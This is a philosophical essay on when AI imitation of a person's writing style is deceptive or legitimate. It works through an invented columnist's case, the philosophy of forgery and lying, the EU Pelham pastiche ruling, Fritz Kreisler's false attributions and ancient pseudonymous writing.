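# When an AI's imitation of a person's style is deceptive and when it is legitimate

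## What it means to imitate a style, and what it means to deceive

AI language models can imitate a particular person's writing style, and speech models can imitate a particular person's voice. People ask for such imitations for many reasons, including jokes, homework, ghostwriting and fraud. The same wording can deceive someone in one case and no one in another, so whether an imitation is deceptive must depend on something besides its wording. Philosophers were working on versions of this problem, in forged paintings and in lying, long before language models existed.

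Take an invented case. Ada Marsh is a living newspaper columnist. She builds long sentences out of lists and then stops dead with a short one, she is rude about mayors, and she nearly always ends on what something cost. Somebody asks an AI model for a column in her manner about a town's plan to sell its swimming pool, a subject Marsh has never touched. The model writes 700 words in favour of the sale. The same 700 words then turn up in four settings:

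- (A) in a chat window, as the reply to the user who asked for Marsh's style;
- (B) online, under a heading that labels the column a parody of Ada Marsh;
- (C) unsigned, on a site where Marsh often publishes;
- (D) on that same site, under the byline "Ada Marsh".

Almost no one would object to A or defend D, but it is hard to explain why in a way that also settles B and C.

### Style, pastiche, parody and forgery

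The encyclopedia entry *Style* (2015) starts from the millennia-old definition of style as the way someone does or makes a thing, "not the what, but the how". A writer's style is therefore the recurring features of how she writes, as distinct from what she says in a given piece. Marsh's lists are part of her style, unlike her opinion of the pool. The two can overlap, since rudeness about mayors is partly a manner and partly a view. "Style" can also mean the common features of a period or a school, but only a personal style can point to an author, so a column in generic 1950s newspaper prose wouldn't make anyone think of Marsh.

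A pastiche is a new work in someone else's style whose maker means the audience to recognise it as an imitation. Dinu, Florescu and Dinu, in *Analyzing Large Language Models’ pastiche ability*, trace the word to the Italian *pasticcio*, a pie of meat and pasta, and describe the modern sense as an open reference to the original, usually a tribute. Their examples include the Sherlock Holmes stories other writers produced after Conan Doyle's death. A parody imitates in order to mock or criticise. The pool column would be a parody if it ran Marsh's lists on for half a page and ended with the price of a single verruca sock. The two categories overlap, and Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*, a legal commentary, raises the question of whether European copyright law still needs a separate category for parody, given how widely the courts now read "pastiche".

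That commentary concerns an April 2026 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how far the maker's intention matters. Two composers had looped roughly two seconds of a Kraftwerk track in their own song. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), a post on an intellectual-property blog, quotes the definition proposed by the court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, which says that a pastiche is, among other things, "intended to be recognised as an imitation". The court dropped the requirement of intention. According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), it is enough that a person familiar with the existing work can recognise the pastiche as one, and the exception does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism. The ruling is about borrowing protected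 elements of existing works, so it settles little about style alone and nothing about honesty as such. But the court's test has a clear advantage when a machine does the imitating, because a judge can apply it without deciding whether the machine meant anything.

A forgery is a work that someone presents as having an origin it does not have. This is close to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's definition, which refers to a false history of production. Forgery comes in two forms. In a copied forgery, a painter duplicates an existing Vermeer and sells the duplicate as the original. In a forgery of style, the painter makes a new picture in Vermeer's manner and sells it as a previously unknown Vermeer. Di Monte (2018), in *Fake*, an entry in a lexicon of aesthetics, notes that many of the most famous fakes are forgeries of style. Di Monte calls these "pastiche", the word Dinu and colleagues use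 for open homage. It seems better to keep the word for open homage, so that one term doesn't cover both honest and dishonest imitation.

False attribution means presenting a work as made by someone who did not make it, and it can happen without a forger. If a student copies a master's drawing as an exercise and a cataloguer later lists the copy under the master's name, Di Monte would class the copy as an accidental fake. Setting D involves a false attribution even if the model produced the text innocently. It is also a forgery of style if the person who added the byline knew it was false.

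One text can move between several of these categories without a word changing. The Romanian novelist Mateiu Caragiale died in 1936 and left a novel, *Under the Seal of Secrecy*, unfinished. According to Dinu and colleagues, a rumour spread through Romanian literary circles in the 1970s that the ending had been found, and for a short time the text passed as possibly genuine. Then the writer Radu Albala revealed that he had written it, and that he had tried to match Caragiale's style closely enough for experts to take the text as his. The continuation functioned as a forgery during the rumour, but is an admired pastiche under Albala's own name. The wording stayed the same while the frame changed. A work's frame is whatever surrounds it and lets an audience know how to take it: the title, the byline, a label, the place of publication, or the request that produced it.

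Dinu and colleagues gave six language models the same task, combining the two simplest methods of machine imitation, instruction and a sample in the prompt. They told each model that it was Mateiu Caragiale and should continue the story, and they supplied the unfinished novel. Albala's version stayed closer to the original than any of the machine versions, though the models, which included GPT-4o, have long been superseded. A third method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen material, here one person's writing. A model fine-tuned on twenty years of Marsh's columns may write like her even when the request never mentions her, so the user may not know whose style it is. Voice cloning is the equivalent for speech. A system uses recordings of a person to produce new sentences in a voice that sounds like theirs.

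### Deceiving, lying and misleading

Traditionally, philosophers define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives this definition and notes that "deceive" is a success verb, meaning that an attempt counts as deceiving only if it produces the false belief. If every reader in setting D realizes the byline is false, whoever put it there has tried to deceive them and failed.

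To lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. Unlike deception, a lie doesn't have to succeed, but it does have to be a statement, made in words or other conventional signs. Faking a limp or wearing a wig is therefore not lying. The editor who prints "by Ada Marsh" over the pool column, knowing the byline is false, lies even if readers doubt it.

Most deception doesn't need a lie. People can mislead with true words. In an example that Mahon discusses, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. People can also deceive without words, by wearing a wedding ring when they are unmarried or a police uniform when they are not police officers. Mahon's list even includes making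 a truthful statement in a faked accent, which is the example closest to imitating a style. Every sentence in the pool column could likewise be accurate, and a reader could still form a false belief about who was talking.

On the standard account of lying, nobody can lie by style alone, because a style isn't a statement. But people can still use style to deceive if their audience treats it as evidence about the author.

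Silence is harder to classify, and the judgment about setting C depends on it. Suppose the editor leaves the byline off so that regular readers will assume Marsh wrote the column. That is deception on the standard account, since the editor arranges the evidence and intends the mistake. Suppose instead that the editor forgot to credit anyone, notices a day later that the comments are full of praise for Marsh, and does nothing. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that one can deceive by omission, by allowing a person to acquire a false belief or to go on holding it. Under a definition that requires the deceiver to cause the belief, the editor in the second case has not deceived anyone. That seems too lenient when correcting the mistake would take one line, though one can think the editor did wrong without calling it deception.

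On the traditional definition, a lie must be addressed to someone, but deception can also reach people who aren't being addressed. People who suspect that the police are tapping their phone can deceive the listening officers while talking only to each other. Similarly, whoever moves the column from the chat window to the website can deceive readers whom the model never addressed.

### Deception without an intention

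The intention clause is useful for judging people because it separates deceivers from those who are merely wrong or unclear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on studying the internal workings of AI models, keeps the clause for machines too, so misleading someone by accident does not count as deception. The clause is more problematic for machines because it is an open question whether a language model intends anything. If it doesn't, an automated publishing system could leave a million readers falsely believing that Marsh wrote something, and there might be no deceiver.

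One response is to drop the requirement that deception be intentional. Chisholm and Feehan allow that deception can be unintentional, and on the resulting definition anyone who causes a false belief deceives. That definition is too broad. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk about C. S. Lewis. By this definition Steffi has deceived him, but many of the philosophers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys would say she has only misled him.

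A rival account tries to exclude accidents and mistakes without referring to anyone's intentions or other mental states. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, developed it from the biology of animal signals, and Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, extends it to people. On this functional account, a thing is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. A function here is, roughly, the effect that explains why a trait or behaviour exists. Krstić's examples include crayfish with large claws that contain little muscle. The crayfish doesn't intend to fool its rivals, but its claws are deceptive because their function is to make it look stronger than it is.

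Suppose the site in setting C runs software that tries out dozens of house styles and keeps whichever draws the most readers. Unsigned columns in Marsh's style win because readers take them for hers. Nobody at the site decided to fool anyone, and perhaps nobody there has read the columns. On the standard account, no one has deceived the readers, but on the functional account the columns are deceptive, because readers' mistake about the author is why the software keeps producing them. If the style wins instead because people enjoy long lists and sudden stops, and some of them happen to think of Marsh, the mistake is a by-product and the functional account finds no deception. Applying the functional account therefore requires knowing why a practice persists, which can be as hard to establish as an intention.

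AI safety researchers have mostly defined deception functionally, with variations that matter. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a large team led from Peking University, defines a signal as deceptive when it meets three conditions: the receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is a rational response to what the receiver now believes, and that belief doesn't match the sender's own. As the survey says, this definition doesn't depend on intention, but the third condition requires the machine to have beliefs, which is almost as contested. The first condition fits imitation badly, because when a reader credits the pool column to Marsh, the site gains, and it is hard to see what the model gains.

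*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a less demanding definition by Park and colleagues, who define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The system need not have beliefs or goals of its own. The paper describes such a definition as useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a given output, since a model may repeat a falsehood merely because its training made that continuation likely. A similar distinction seems to apply to imitation. Function and effect are mostly enough to judge whether a website or a product deceives its readers, but to blame a person for it, one usually wants to know what that person intended or at least noticed.

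### Sincere assertion and performance

An actor who announces on stage that he has poisoned the king has not lied to the audience. One common explanation is that he doesn't intend anybody to believe it, and another is that he hasn't asserted anything, because he spoke the words without vouching for their truth. The two usually lead to the same conclusion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where they don't, in which a novelist writes a book hoping that readers will take it for a true story in disguise. The novelist lies according to the first explanation but not the second. Even if this isn't a lie, the novelist still deceives any readers who believe the story, so calling something a performance doesn't make it honest.

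*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models, distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine, first-person claim that something is true, and a performative assertion is one that both speakers know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Its honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a role at a user's request does not break them. The document treats deception as broader than lying, and includes false impressions created through technically true statements, misleading implication or deceptive framing.

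In setting A, the pool column is a performance by this definition, because the user asked for Marsh's manner and knows that the model is not reporting its own opinion of municipal swimming. But the definition refers only to what *both speakers* know, and other people can read the column after the conversation ends. A downstream reader is someone who reads the text later and never saw the request. In setting C, that reader may well take the column as Marsh's sincere assertion, although neither Marsh nor anyone else made one.

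### Three false beliefs

An imitation can deceive a reader in at least three ways. The reader may falsely believe that Marsh wrote the column, that Marsh holds its views, or that a human wrote it. The table shows whether readers are likely to hold each belief in each setting, assuming that readers of B notice the label and readers of C know Marsh's work.

| Setting | Marsh made it | Marsh holds these views | A human made it |
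|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chat reply on request | No risk | Some risk | No risk |
| B. Labelled parody | Little risk | Some risk | High risk |
| C. Unsigned, on her usual site | High risk | High risk | High risk |
| D. Under her byline | Near certain | Near certain | Near certain |

People tend to overlook the middle column. The user in setting A knows that a machine wrote the text, but may still believe that Ada Marsh would sell the pool, when the model only guessed this or wrote it at the user's request. A parody carries a similar risk, because parodists normally exaggerate opinions that their target really has, so readers infer a real opinion from the exaggerated one.

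If Marsh instead has an assistant draft a column, reads it, agrees with every line and signs it, readers who think she wrote it are wrong about the author but right about her views. If the assistant was an AI, readers who think a human wrote the column are wrong about that too. These mistakes can harm different people. A false belief about Marsh's views can harm her even among readers who don't care who wrote the words, while a reader who wrongly thought the column was human work may feel cheated even though Marsh has lost nothing.

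## The view that imitation is honest unless it is passed off as the person's own work

The simplest account of dishonest imitation deals only with the first of those beliefs, the one about who made the work. On this view, a style asserts nothing, so a long list followed by a short sentence may be tiresome or well judged, but it can't be false. An imitation, however good, is dishonest only when somebody claims that it came from a person who didn't make it.

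This explains how Radu Albala's ending to the Caragiale novel could stop being a hoax even though its wording stayed the same. It also fits the way people learn. Music students routinely write exercises in the style of Palestrina or Bach, and Reece points out in *Why You Really Can Forge a Musical Work* that a musical forger needs the same skills. Nobody suspects the students of fraud, because they hand in the exercises under their own names.

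### Forgery as a false claim about origin

Nelson Goodman gave the view its best-known definition in *Languages of Art* (1968). He defines a forgery as an object "falsely purporting to have the history of production requisite" for an original work. The history of production covers who made the object, when and how. The definition doesn't mention resemblance, so whether a copy of a Vermeer is a forgery depends on whether it is passed off as the original, for example with a false certificate, and not on how good the copy is.

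The definition is easiest to apply when an original exists, and the pool column has none. *Copies, Replicas, and Counterfeits*, a philosophy paper that discusses Goodman's definition, argues that there can be counterfeits without an original. When there is no original, it seems natural to read the "requisite" history as what any genuine Marsh column must have, namely that Marsh wrote it.

Forgery of style is nearly the only kind of forgery possible in music and writing. Goodman held that nobody can forge a known piece of music, because any accurate score or performance is that piece. He thought the same of texts, so a word-for-word copy of a real Marsh column is a Marsh column, though someone could still forge the manuscript. Reece replies that forgeries of style are still possible, which the philosopher Jerrold Levinson calls inventive forgeries.

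Reece's main example is a set of six "rediscovered" Haydn keyboard sonatas from the winter of 1993–94. The forger had based the opening of each sonata on four bars that Haydn had noted down in a draft catalogue, so the sonatas seemed to match pieces missing for 200 years. H. C. Robbins Landon, a leading Haydn scholar, announced them as the scoop of the century and a month later had to call them a hoax. The imitation was good enough to fool Landon, but the forger evidently didn't think style would be enough and supplied a false history as well.

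The philosopher Michael Wreen's definition of forgery depends partly on how people present an object. *Forgery* (2002) defines a forged XY, roughly, as something that isn't a genuine XY but that someone represents as one, intending to deceive. X is the source and Y is the kind of thing, as in "Vermeer painting" or "Marsh column". Something is therefore a forgery only in relation to a particular source and kind of thing. With Marsh's name on it, the pool column is a forged Marsh column but a genuine newspaper column.

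The intention clause changes which works count as forgeries. If a cataloguer mistakenly lists the student's drawing under the master's name, Goodman's wording seems to make the drawing a forgery, since it now purports to have a history it lacks. On Wreen's analysis it is only misattributed, as is a column that gets the wrong byline through a software fault. Wreen's version seems better as a definition of forgery, because calling something a forgery normally means accusing someone. But readers of the misattributed column are as wrong about its author as readers of a forged one, and in both cases the error comes from the byline rather than the prose.

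### Imitation in the open

Besides making no false claim, an imitator can make sure people notice the imitation. In *Pastiche* (2007), the film scholar Richard Dyer treats this as the defining feature of pastiche and uses it to distinguish pastiche from plagiarism, forgery and hoaxes, whose makers conceal what they are doing.

In *Palimpsests* (1982), the literary theorist Gérard Genette describes a "pastiche contract" between writer and reader. Somewhere, in some form, the reader finds the names of both the imitator and the person imitated, and learns that one is imitating the other. In 1908, Marcel Proust began retelling a recent scandal, about a swindler who claimed he could manufacture diamonds, in the manner of various French writers. The heading of one piece credits it to Gustave Flaubert, who had been dead for 28 years. The heading would be a false attribution on its own, but it is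 part of the joke in a book called *Pastiches et mélanges* with Proust's name on the cover.

The idea that imitation is honest when it is open goes back at least to ancient Rome. Seneca the Elder, a writer on rhetoric, reports that the poet Ovid admired a phrase of Virgil's and reused it, as he had many of Virgil's lines. According to Seneca, Ovid's friend Gallio said that Ovid did this to borrow openly, not to steal, and wanted people to notice. Because Ovid borrowed words and not just a style, he had, if anything, more reason to be open about it. But the phrase, *plena deo* ("full of the god"), doesn't appear in any surviving text of Virgil, so a modern reader who came across it in Ovid couldn't recognize the borrowing without Seneca's note.

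An imitation can be obvious to one audience and mislead another. In *Fakes and Fibs in the Music Division*, Baumgart (2023) describes sorting the papers of the American composer Charles Wuorinen at the Library of Congress and finding a recording of a seventeenth-century vocal duet by "Anonymous of Greenwich". According to the liner notes, the score had turned up wedged in a cider barrel under a Greenwich Village townhouse, and the pirate Captain Kidd had heard the piece and got a headache. Wuorinen had written it in 1973, apparently for a friend's wedding, and guests who knew him probably got the joke at once. Fifty years later, Baumgart searched several databases for the anonymous composer without success, and confirmed who had written the duet only from Wuorinen's manuscript.

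In Pelham, the Kraftwerk case, the CJEU set a test under European copyright law. Someone who is familiar with the earlier work and has "the requisite intellectual understanding", as IPKat quotes the judgment, must be able to recognise an artistic or creative dialogue with that work. The dialogue can be an open imitation of the work's style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The new work must also differ noticeably from the earlier one. The court left it to the German courts to decide whether the song itself meets the test.

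This standard makes sense for copyright, since a tribute to Kraftwerk shouldn't become an infringement because a listener has never heard of them. It would work differently as a test of honesty, because it relies on the readers who know a writer's work well, and they are the ones most at risk of being deceived. A reader who has never heard of Ada Marsh can't mistake a column for hers.

### Kreisler's old masters

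For thirty years, starting in about 1905, the violinist Fritz Kreisler performed short pieces that he had written himself but credited to Vivaldi, Couperin, Pugnani and other composers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. On this view, the false credit made his imitations dishonest. The printed music named him only as arranger, according to *Kreisler's "Transcriptions"*, a 1935 newspaper report in Papers Past. The report counts 14 such pieces, while VAN Magazine counts 17.

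Kreisler backed up the names with stories. Tully Potter's notes for Hyperion Records quote him telling the *New York Times* in 1909 that he had found the pieces in an old convent in the south of France. He said he owned 53 manuscripts, of which five were "more or less valueless". A publisher brought out fourteen of the fakes in 1910 as "Classical Manuscripts" and sold 70,000 copies in six months.

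While preparing a lecture, Olin Downes, the music critic of the *New York Times*, looked for the original of a "Pugnani" piece, the Praeludium and Allegro. Baumgart recounts that Downes asked the Library of Congress, which had no copy. Downes then asked Kreisler, who admitted that he had written the pieces himself. Kreisler had already asked his publisher to list them as his own in its 1935 catalogue. The story made the front page on 8 February 1935.

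The case is useful here because style did little to deceive Kreisler's audiences. They believed they were hearing Pugnani because the programme named him as the composer. Potter says that Kreisler's Vivaldi sounded nothing like the real one, and that nobody noticed because so little of the old music was in circulation. Kreisler himself said that he had not tried to stick closely to the style of the period.

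The composer Havergal Brian drew nearly the distinction that the view needs. In a June 1935 column, which the Havergal Brian Society's *What is truth?* reprints, Brian compared Kreisler with Hubert Parry, whose oratorio *Judith* contains an aria that made Brian think more of Bach and Handel than of Parry. Brian thought Kreisler had worked with no less skill, "apart from the manner of announcement (which is not my concern)". On the view that imitation is honest until someone passes it off, the manner of announcement is the whole concern. Parry signed his aria. (Brian's own column appeared under a pen name, "La main gauche".)

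The English critic Ernest Newman took the announcement more seriously. He called Kreisler's behaviour unethical and likely to discredit genuine arrangements of old music, according to an extract from Harry Haskell's history of the early-music revival in On Overgrown Path's *Hoax that fooled music critics for 30 years* (2007). This is a good complaint about attributions. If one famous violinist's "arrangement of Pugnani" contains no Pugnani, people have less reason to believe the next arranger. A reader's comment on Slipped Disc, which is a weak source, says Newman also argued that baroque music was so formulaic that any trained musician could write it. According to the comment, Kreisler dared him to write a piece that would fool the caretaker of the Queen's Hall. If Newman had been right about the formulas, a baroque style would have been poor evidence of a baroque composer, and the false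 names would have mattered even more.

Kreisler said in his defence that as a young man he needed to fill out his programmes and found it tactless to keep repeating his own name on them. That explains why he wanted another name, but an invented one would have worked as well without attributing his work to a real composer. He also said he had done the old composers a service, since hardly anybody had heard Pugnani or Porpora before he began composing in their names. This seems to make things worse, because Kreisler's "Pugnani" was the only Pugnani many listeners knew, so they had nothing to check it against. Futility Closet's *Error on the G String* (2010) quotes the *Portland Oregonian* asking what would have happened if he had died without confessing.

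Kreisler's best-known reply was "The name changes, the value remains", in the version given by Interlude's *The Kreisler Scandal*. That may be true of the music, though it conflicts with the philosopher Denis Dutton's rival view that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. But the reply doesn't answer the charge that Kreisler had lied about where the music came from. The names also affected how people heard it. Critics scolded him for playing his own trifles alongside superb pieces credited to Pugnani and Couperin, when he had written all of them. Writing in the magazine *The Strad*, Montagu-Nathan (1935) noted that the violinist Vieuxtemps had published such pieces openly as "in the old style", and thought it debatable whether Kreisler's would have been so warmly received under that label.

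Plenty of people forgave Kreisler. TIME's *Music* (1935) quotes the violinist Efrem Zimbalist, who had been in on the secret, saying that Kreisler "had a perfect right to attribute them to any one he pleased". Downes thought that the main harm, if any, was to the feelings of the people Kreisler had hoaxed. One can agree with Downes about the harm and still think Zimbalist is wrong, because whether someone lied is a separate question from how much the lie mattered. The view discussed here addresses only whether someone lied.

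### Works written under a teacher's name

Kreisler's attributions deceived concertgoers because they believed them. If everyone had known that "Pugnani" on a Kreisler programme meant a piece by Kreisler in an older style, the name would have been harmless. Some scholars think that readers of many ancient texts understood the names on them in a similar way.

Followers of ancient philosophers and religious teachers often wrote under the teacher's name. Iamblichus, a philosopher writing around 300 AD, praised the Pythagoreans for crediting their work to Pythagoras instead of seeking glory for themselves. Most critical scholars doubt that the apostle Paul wrote several of the New Testament letters that carry his name, including the two to Timothy. David Meade argues in *Pseudonymity and Canon* (1986) that such attributions identified a text as part of an authoritative tradition rather than stating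 who wrote it. If the first readers understood them that way, the writers made no false claim about authorship.

The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman rejects this in *Forged* (2011) and, more fully, in *Forgery and Counterforgery* (2013). His main evidence is how ancient people reacted when they discovered the deception. They called such works "lies" and "bastards." The physician Galen describes seeing a book for sale in Rome under his name. An educated bystander read two lines, said that the style wasn't Galen's and the title was false, and tore the title off. Around 200 AD, the Christian writer Tertullian reported that a church elder in Asia Minor had been caught inventing stories about Paul, confessed that he had done it out of love for him, and lost his position anyway. On the Pythagoreans, Ehrman objects that Iamblichus wrote some eight centuries after Pythagoras and is therefore a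 poor witness to what the early school did.

One reply is that the outrage was often about something else. Tertullian's main worry was that women were citing the elder's stories to justify teaching and baptising, so the elder might have kept his post if his stories had not supported this. Another reply is that the evidence overrepresents complaints, because readers who understood a convention had no reason to complain about it. Irene Peirano's *The Rhetoric of the Roman Fake* (2012) connects many Latin fakes with the rhetorical schools, where writing in the person of a famous figure was a normal exercise.

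In *Content and Form* (2017), a direct rejoinder to Ehrman, Armin Baum argues that ancient readers judged authorship mainly by content, so a letter or lecture could count as a person's own if the thoughts were theirs, even when someone else had chosen the words. That would excuse a secretary, or a pupil writing up the master's lectures, but not a pupil who put the master's name on doctrines he had made up, just as Marsh's assistant couldn't use her name for opinions she had never held.

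Ehrman seems to have the stronger argument about whether there was any general convention. A letter that the priest Salvian of Marseille wrote in the fifth century is especially hard to reconcile with one. Salvian had circulated a tract under the name "Timothy", and his bishop asked why. Without quite admitting that he was the author, Salvian answered that readers should care about a book's worth, not the name on it. Kreisler later made the same defence. But Salvian also said that the writer had avoided using his own name because an obscure one would have robbed the work of authority. This undermines the defence, because a borrowed name can lend authority only if at least some readers believe it.

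Still, Ehrman's evidence doesn't rule out a particular school in which everybody knew the custom, and under this view, following it there would not be dishonest. The view is therefore more flexible than its slogan suggests, because what a name means depends on how readers understand it, and the same must be true of a missing name.

### The four settings

Setting A is honest on this view. The user asked for a column in Marsh's manner, so the request supplies Genette's contract, however close the imitation is. The model would be dishonest if it added that this is a lost column of Marsh's from 2009, but that would be an ordinary false claim about origin.

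On this view, the false byline in setting D is dishonest, though the ancient cases suggest one exception. If the site's readers knew that "Ada Marsh" was a house name for a rotating staff of writers, the byline would not mislead them.

Setting B is honest too, provided that readers take in the label, but they may not. In 1998 an English court ruled against a newspaper over spoof diaries of the politician Alan Clark, even though the paper had named the real writer. B also doesn't fully meet Genette's contract, because the label "A parody of Ada Marsh" identifies Y but not X, and most readers will assume X is human. Whether that matters depends on what a claim about origin covers. Goodman's history of production includes how a work came about as well as who made it, so a false statement that a human wrote the parody would count against the parody's honesty, but merely not mentioning the model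 probably wouldn't.

Readers of A or B may still come to believe that Marsh wants to sell the pool, and this view doesn't address that belief. One could extend the view to cover false claims about a person's opinions, but Goodman and Wreen were writing about where works come from, and their definitions don't cover such claims.

C is the hard case because nobody has put Marsh's name on anything. Taken strictly, the view wrongly implies that C is as honest as A even if the editor left the byline off so that regular readers would credit Marsh.

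A defender can reply that people make claims without words, and that the frame in C amounts to one. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* allows for this, since it counts a work as authentic only if it has the history that it is represented as having "or gives the impression of having". On some sites a blank byline means that the staff wrote the piece. If this site tends to leave Marsh's own columns unsigned because everyone knows who writes them, a blank byline attributes the column to her as well as her signature would. The court's test in Pelham also supports this reply, though the judges didn't have this use in mind. Someone who knows Marsh's columns well couldn't recognise this one as an imitation, so under that test it is a concealed imitation whatever the editor intended.

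This reply saves the verdict but concedes that the style helped lead readers to credit Marsh. If the site and the blank byline had stayed the same but the prose had been flat committee English, hardly anyone would have thought of her. The lists and sudden stops were therefore part of the reason readers took the work as hers. Goodman comes close to conceding this in *Ways of Worldmaking*. He treats style as the features of a work that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school, and calls it a metaphorical signature, while insisting that a literal signature is no part of style. People can rely on a metaphorical signature even though it doesn't assert anything.

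The view is more defensible if amended to say that imitation is honest unless a statement, or the style and the frame together, gives the expected readers good reason to credit the person imitated. What counts as good reason can change over time. Strykowski (2026), in *Changing Attitudes About Musical Counterfeits*, reviews Reece's 2025 book on musical forgery, in which Reece argues that audiences generally presumed musical works to be genuine until about the Second World War, after which listeners, and scholars above all, grew suspicious. De Pue (2025), in *Book Talk*, reports Reece's view that the question of who wrote what is newly relevant in the age of AI because any text may now be a fake. If newspaper readers come to assume that unsigned prose in a familiar manner is probably machine-made, the column in C will mislead fewer of them. For now, many would still credit Marsh. We can't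 learn from a definition of forgery how many readers would credit her on a site with no connection to her, where they would have only the style to go on.

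## The view that the falsehood lies in how the work was made

If the pool column appeared unsigned on a site with no connection to Ada Marsh, and none of its readers had heard of her, nobody would credit the wrong person. But most readers would assume a person wrote it, and they might admire that person's wit or believe he or she had at least seen the pool. A second view of dishonest imitation starts from mistakes like these. It holds that the important falsehood is about how a work was made, and that a false name matters mostly because it also misleads readers about that.

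Philosophers arrived at the view by asking what is wrong with a fake that looks as good as the real thing. Their usual example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics had dismissed after the First World War. He planned to forge a Vermeer, let the critics praise it, and then reveal that he had painted it. Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), describes how he used brushes of pure badger hair, so that no modern bristle could stick in the paint, along with hand-crushed lapis lazuli, old canvases and seventeenth-century varnish recipes. In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a leading authority on Dutch painting called it "every inch a Vermeer". He earned so much that he put off the revelation and kept forging. One of his fakes reached the collection of Hermann Göring. After the war van Meegeren stood trial for selling a national treasure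 to the enemy, and some critics refused to believe his defence that he had painted it himself.

### A fake that looks as good as the original

The Rotterdam picture looked the same after the confession as before. The writer Arthur Koestler held that forgery has no bearing on a work's aesthetic qualities, so anyone who prefers an inferior original to a superior forgery is confused at best and a snob at worst. The art critic Blake Gopnik went further in an essay that New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) discussed, arguing that a fake good enough to fool experts can give everyone else pleasure and even insight, and that forgers sometimes supply works a great artist never got around to making. His argument implies that Marsh's readers should be grateful for the pool column.

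In 1965 the philosopher Alfred Lessing asked what is wrong with a forgery. He agreed with Koestler about the beauty of the object, but thought van Meegeren's forged Vermeers lacked originality. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, explains that Lessing meant the originality of an artist's or a school's whole output, judged against its own time. Vermeer's way of painting was an achievement in the seventeenth century. Someone who adopts it in 1937 adds nothing to the history of art, and the picture lacks what Lessing called artistic integrity because its style doesn't match its real date.

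Irvin raises two objections. If Georges Braque had sold his Cubist paintings as Picasso's, they would have been forgeries even though their style suited their date. And many artists, such as the duo Komar & Melamid, openly use older styles to comment on art and its history without forging anything. Both objections apply to the pool column. Marsh is alive, so an imitation of her has no gap in date. Lessing's complaint would also count equally against the column in the chat window and the column under her byline, since neither is original, so unoriginality can't be what makes an imitation dishonest, though it may be a reason to think less of it.

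### Forgery as misrepresented achievement

Dutton places the fault in what people believe about the object, rather than in the object itself. Lessing had claimed that forgery is possible in the creative arts but not in the performing arts. Dutton answers with an invented listener, Smith, who is dazzled by the speed of a pianist on a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Smith loses his enthusiasm when Jones mentions that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Koestler would have to call Smith a snob, but Dutton thinks he is right, because he had been admiring a feat of playing that nobody had performed.

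Dutton then treats every work as a performance in this sense. A person makes a painting or a poem with particular materials and under particular limits, and people can't fully appreciate it without some idea of those limits. Dutton gives the example of a convention in fifteenth-century Italian painting that the Virgin's robe must be red and her cloak blue. A viewer who knows this sees more than a pleasant colour scheme, because they can see how each painter dealt with the restriction. Filippino Lippi, for instance, covered the robe completely. Judging a work therefore includes judging an achievement, and a forgery causes people to misjudge it. Van Meegeren's achievement was to imitate seventeenth-century pictures effectively in the twentieth century, which is far from negligible but isn't what Vermeer achieved. Dutton concludes that forgery belongs to a wider class of cases that share the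 fault of "misrepresentation of achievement".

This fault and false attribution can each occur without the other. A musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece prepared in advance misleads the audience, though the right name is on the programme. Conversely, Dutton thinks some decent stanzas by Keats would need no radical reappraisal if they turned out to be Shelley's. Kreisler's case also fits the account, although he understated his achievement by posing as an arranger of Pugnani.

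Rowe (2013) argues in *The Problem of Perfect Fakes* that two works can look exactly alike and still be different works because their histories differ. In 2007 a man named Lassman sent lightly altered Jane Austen texts to publishers' readers under the name "Alison Laydee". One was *Northanger Abbey*, which satirises the late-1790s craze for Gothic novels. Rowe notes that when publication slipped past 1816, Austen already worried that the satire was dated. As a new novel in 2007 it would have been even more dated, though the text had barely changed. Similarly, in journalism, "The mayor has never swum a length there" is a finding if Marsh asked around, but only a guess if a model produced it.

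Irvin doubts that achievement deserves so much weight. She imagines critics learning that the painter of an admired picture was losing her sight, and had worked through a small magnifying glass while holding the rest of the canvas in memory. The achievement is greater than anyone knew, but a clumsy mismatch between two parts of the picture is still a flaw. That seems right about the picture's merit, but it is a weaker objection to an account of honesty. A dealer who invented the story about her failing sight would deceive buyers whether or not painting under that difficulty can make a picture better.

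### What fakes do to the real works

Irvin's own account also covers how forgeries affect the way people see an artist's other work. She argues that people learn to appreciate difficult art partly on trust. When something puzzles them in a picture by an artist they already admire, they give it the benefit of the doubt, look harder, and sometimes come to see the point of it. A forger whose work goes undetected exploits that trust. Van Meegeren gave his figures deep-set, hollowed eyes that look more like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities than like anything in Vermeer. While the fakes passed as genuine, experts would have counted those eyes among Vermeer's traits. The experts even admired the pictures more because the eyes suited the taste of the 1930s. Van Meegeren also forged Hals and de Hooch, so all three painters would have seemed to share features that were really his.

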